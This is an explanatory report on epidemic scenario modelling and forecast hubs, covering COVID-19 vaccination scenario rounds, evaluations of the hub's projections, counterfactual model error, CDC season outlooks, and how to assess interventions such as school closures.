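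The projected totals with schools open and closed overlap so much that comparing a mild run with schools open to a severe run with schools closed would suggest that closure tripled admissions. In each pair of runs that differ only in whether schools close, closure prevents a quarter of admissions. The projected effect of closure can therefore be much more certain than either projected total. But that reduction comes from the modellers' assumption about how much closure reduces contacts, and pairing the runs can't correct a wrong assumption.

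### A round on COVID-19 vaccination

The US Scenario Modeling Hub prepared a round for CDC's vaccine advisers, who met in June 2024 to discuss that autumn's COVID-19 vaccine. Loo, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025*, describe how it worked. Nine teams projected admissions and deaths from 28 April 2024 to 26 April 2025 under six scenarios, which combined three possible recommendations with two speeds of viral evolution:

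- CDC recommends the new vaccine to nobody, to high-risk groups only, or to everyone aged six months or older.
- The virus escapes existing immunity at a rate of 20% or 50% a year.

To keep the comparison clear, the organisers had all teams assume that the vaccine would arrive on 1 September, be 75% effective against hospitalisation at first, and reach the same share of each eligible group as the year before, about 21% of adults. Each team made its own assumptions about how quickly immunity fades and how well the vaccine prevents infection.

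The hub combined the nine models with a linear pool, so the final range reflects the disagreement among them. It projected 931,000 admissions and 62,000 deaths with fast escape and no recommendation. The next table gives the projected reduction in admissions compared with no recommendation, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Recommendation | Slow escape | Fast escape |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk groups only | 11% (6% to 16%) | 8% (5% to 11%) |
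| Everyone | 15% (9% to 21%) | 11% (7% to 16%) |

With fast immune escape, recommending the vaccine to everyone prevented 104,000 admissions, 28,000 more than recommending it to high-risk groups alone. About 11,000 of those 28,000 were among people aged 65 or over, who were eligible under both policies. They benefited because vaccinated younger people infected them less often, so the 11,000 figure depends on the teams' own assumptions about infection.

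CDC did recommend the vaccine to everyone, but the year went differently from all six scenarios. COVID-19 peaked in August, with a smaller wave in January, whereas the teams had expected the main wave in December and January. Projections of weekly deaths were more reliable, and their 95% intervals contained close to 95% of outcomes under the scenarios that matched CDC's policy.

Loo and colleagues say that the projections are useful for comparing vaccination policies, not for forecasting. They acknowledge that the summer wave gave many people immunity before the vaccine arrived, so the projections may have overstated the number of admissions it prevented. They expect the percentage reductions to hold, which is plausible, but the accurate death projections don't confirm it. Those deaths occurred in a country where everyone was offered the vaccine, and the number that would have occurred without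 that offer could not be observed.

### What evaluators can score

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) covers the hub's 14 public rounds from February 2021 to November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams made projections 12 to 52 weeks ahead. The hub had produced nearly 1.8 million projections since December 2020.

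The evaluators first checked the scenarios' assumptions. Most scenarios came in pairs meant to enclose the true value, such as vaccine coverage of 70% and 80%. The evaluators had data to check 19 of the 28 pairs across the rounds, and 14 of those enclosed the true value. They could not check the early rounds' assumptions about distancing and other restrictions because they found no sufficiently detailed data on compliance.

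New variants were the main reason the scenarios diverged from what happened. The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before a variant they had not included took over. The evaluators dropped all later weeks, and in the remaining weeks kept only the one or two scenarios closest to actual events. This left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

In those weeks, the linear pool was more reliable than any single model. It ranked in the top three for 39 of 42 combinations of round and target, and first for 19. Its 95% intervals contained 80% of admissions outcomes, compared with 42% for the median model. Its WIS for admissions was 39% better than that of a baseline that carried the starting level forward. Like the forecast hubs, it predicted turning points poorly, and its median identified only 24% of the periods when cases, admissions or deaths were rising.

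If the models had been well calibrated, the scenarios closest to reality should also have scored best. They did so in only 24 of the 42 combinations. In the others, the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, explain how this happens. The gap between a projection and the outcome has two parts:

observed gap = model error + effect of the scenario's not coming true

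The invented table below shows a model that projected admissions at 30% and 50% vaccine coverage. Actual coverage was 40%.

| Coverage | Model's projection | True admissions at that coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 800 | 1,000 |
| 40% | none | 800 |
| 50% | 600 | 650 |

Evaluators see only the 800 admissions that occurred at 40% coverage. The projection for 30% coverage was also 800, but the match is a coincidence. The model's projection was 200 too low for that scenario, and the higher actual coverage prevented 200 admissions. The model estimated that the extra vaccination would prevent 800 − 600 = 200 admissions, far fewer than the true 350.

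If coverage had instead reached exactly 50%, evaluators would have compared 600 with 650 and judged the projection good, without seeing the much larger error at 30%. Nobody can score the estimated effect directly, because it is the difference between two projections and at most one of them can come true. Howerton and colleagues did not try to assess such effects in their evaluation.

Howerton and Lessler propose two ways around the problem that use differences between places. Evaluators can rerun each model with every state's actual coverage and estimate how the model's error changes as coverage rises. Or they can use the states' actual coverage and admissions to estimate what each state would have reported at 30% and at 50%. In a simulation with 50 places and a known truth, both methods estimated the models' average errors more accurately than scoring the closest scenario did. The simulation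 had perfect data and models that closely resembled the truth, so real evaluations would be harder.

Howerton and Lessler think that estimating what each state would have reported is usually the better method. It would also answer the officials' original question, because comparing estimated admissions at the two levels of coverage gives an estimate of the vaccine's effect.

### CDC's season outlooks

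CDC publishes an outlook each August on how heavily COVID-19, influenza and RSV will burden hospitals, and checks it the following year. Each outlook combines expert judgement with a few scenarios for COVID-19. CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the experts expected a combined peak similar to or lower than the year before. The combined peak was 19.3 admissions per 100,000 people a week, within 20% of the previous year's 21. The experts had also expected a similar or lower peak for influenza, but the country had its first high-severity influenza season since 2017-18. A lower COVID-19 peak helped to keep the combined peak close to expectations.

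The two COVID-19 scenarios gave peaks of 7.2 to 9.7 and 4.2 to 5.8 per 100,000. CDC used different data in each to estimate the size of the summer wave. The observed peak was 4.2, at the bottom of the lower range. This is weak evidence that the model behind that range was right, because both scenarios assumed that a variant able to evade immunity would emerge by November, and none did.

To calculate how many admissions influenza vaccination would prevent, CDC assumed that the vaccine would be 41% effective at preventing adult hospitalisation. Two study networks later estimated its effectiveness at 41% and 55%. Researchers can measure effectiveness by comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated patients, but they cannot test the calculation as a whole.

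For the following season, CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the total was again within the expected range, at 16.6 per 100,000, down from 19.5 the year before. The scenarios predicted the timing of the COVID-19 peak to within about a week but overestimated its height. COVID-19 admissions peaked at 2.0 per 100,000, less than half the previous winter's 4.2.

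CDC lists several possible reasons for the lower admissions: immunity from a large summer wave, the absence of a new variant with strong immune escape, milder variants, better protection from past infections and vaccinations, and less testing or reporting. It doesn't say how much each contributed. If a state had launched a new vaccination campaign that autumn, someone comparing its admissions with the scenarios, or with the previous winter, could easily have credited the campaign with halving them.

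### What an assessment would need

Each part of the 300-admission gap in the school example calls for its own evidence.

| Evidence | Question it helps answer | Do forecast hubs have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dated records of each measure, by place | Which weeks could the closure have affected? | No, though researchers have compiled such records |
| Measured behaviour before and after | Did people become careful before the schools closed? | No |
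| Stated assumptions | Had the teams already allowed for a closure? | Only if a team describes them |
| A comparison group or a model of the counterfactual | What would have happened with schools open? | No, but scenario hubs have models |

A comparison group is a set of similar places that didn't adopt the measure. Suppose two states each have 500 admissions a week. One closes its schools and reaches 700, while the other keeps them open and reaches 900. The estimated effect is a reduction of 200 admissions a week, or 22%, provided the two epidemics would otherwise have grown equally fast. If the governor closed the schools because infections were rising unusually fast, the true effect is larger. If people in that state were already more careful, it is smaller, and data on contacts or movement could reveal this.

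The result also may not apply to the next closure. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (2024) points out that conditions change as an epidemic proceeds, partly because of earlier interventions. A closure that prevented 22% of admissions when few people were immune could prevent a smaller share once most people are immune.

When every place adopts a measure at once, there is no comparison group, so researchers need a model to estimate the measure's effect. They commonly add the measure to an epidemic model and fit it to the data, but *Causal Inference Using Augmented Epidemic Models* (2024) warns that the resulting estimates can be inconsistent, meaning that even unlimited data would not bring them to the true effect. *SL-BiLEM* (2026), which tests a model that includes people's behaviour, found that changing the basic transmission rate by 20% could change the estimated effect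 of a policy by up to 114%, but the ranking of the policies stayed the same. Officials can therefore put more trust in a model's ranking of measures than in its estimate of how many admissions a measure prevented.

Dated policy records let modellers simulate what might have happened under different measures. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) describes a model in which simulated contacts respond to policy and to admissions. The researchers gave it the measures that governments had actually taken, then replaced them with alternatives from late October and late November 2020. They chose those dates because tightening and relaxing measures had the strongest effects in the model then, so the results are not typical of other weeks.

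### Inside the forecast hubs or beside them

The main argument for adding this work to forecast hubs is that they already have the teams, the data and a dated archive. The technical obstacle is small, because *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes one set of tools for both forecasts and scenario projections. A hub could ask for conditional forecasts when a decision is pending. In the school example, the team would submit 1,100 if schools stay open, 850 if they close, and a 40% chance of closure. Runge and colleagues note that scenarios with probabilities can be combined into an ordinary forecast, so the hub could still publish its 1,000. It would also have a record of the effect each team expected, filed before anyone knew the outcome.

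One reason to assess interventions separately from forecasting is time. Forecast teams have a few hours on a Wednesday, whereas the COVID-19 scenario hub took between 3 and 86 days to design a round, with a median of about a month, because organisers had to agree with officials on the questions and with modellers on the definitions. Another reason is that many of the best forecasting models are statistical and have no component that a school closure would change, so their teams would have to drop out or guess its effect.

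Readers might confuse scenario projections with forecasts. CDC had to state that its 2024-25 outlook was not a forecast. In England, modellers projected the course of COVID-19 for each stage of the government's 2021 plan to lift restrictions. *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* notes that their work was one of the few public parts of the advice to ministers, which made it an easy target for opponents of the policy. The paper's main lesson for communication is that the projections were plausible scenarios, not detailed forecasts. If a hub published both on the same page, a poor match between a scenario and the outcome could make readers trust its weekly forecasts less.

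The arguments for keeping forecast and scenario hubs separate seem stronger for routine seasons, when officials rarely face a decision that a three-week forecast could inform. Forecast teams could still list any measure they expect in the short record of assumptions suggested in the previous section. A scenario hub could open a round when a decision approaches, as the COVID-19 hub did before the vaccine meeting. Researchers who later compare places with and without the measure would then have files from both hubs, including what each team expected before the schools closed.
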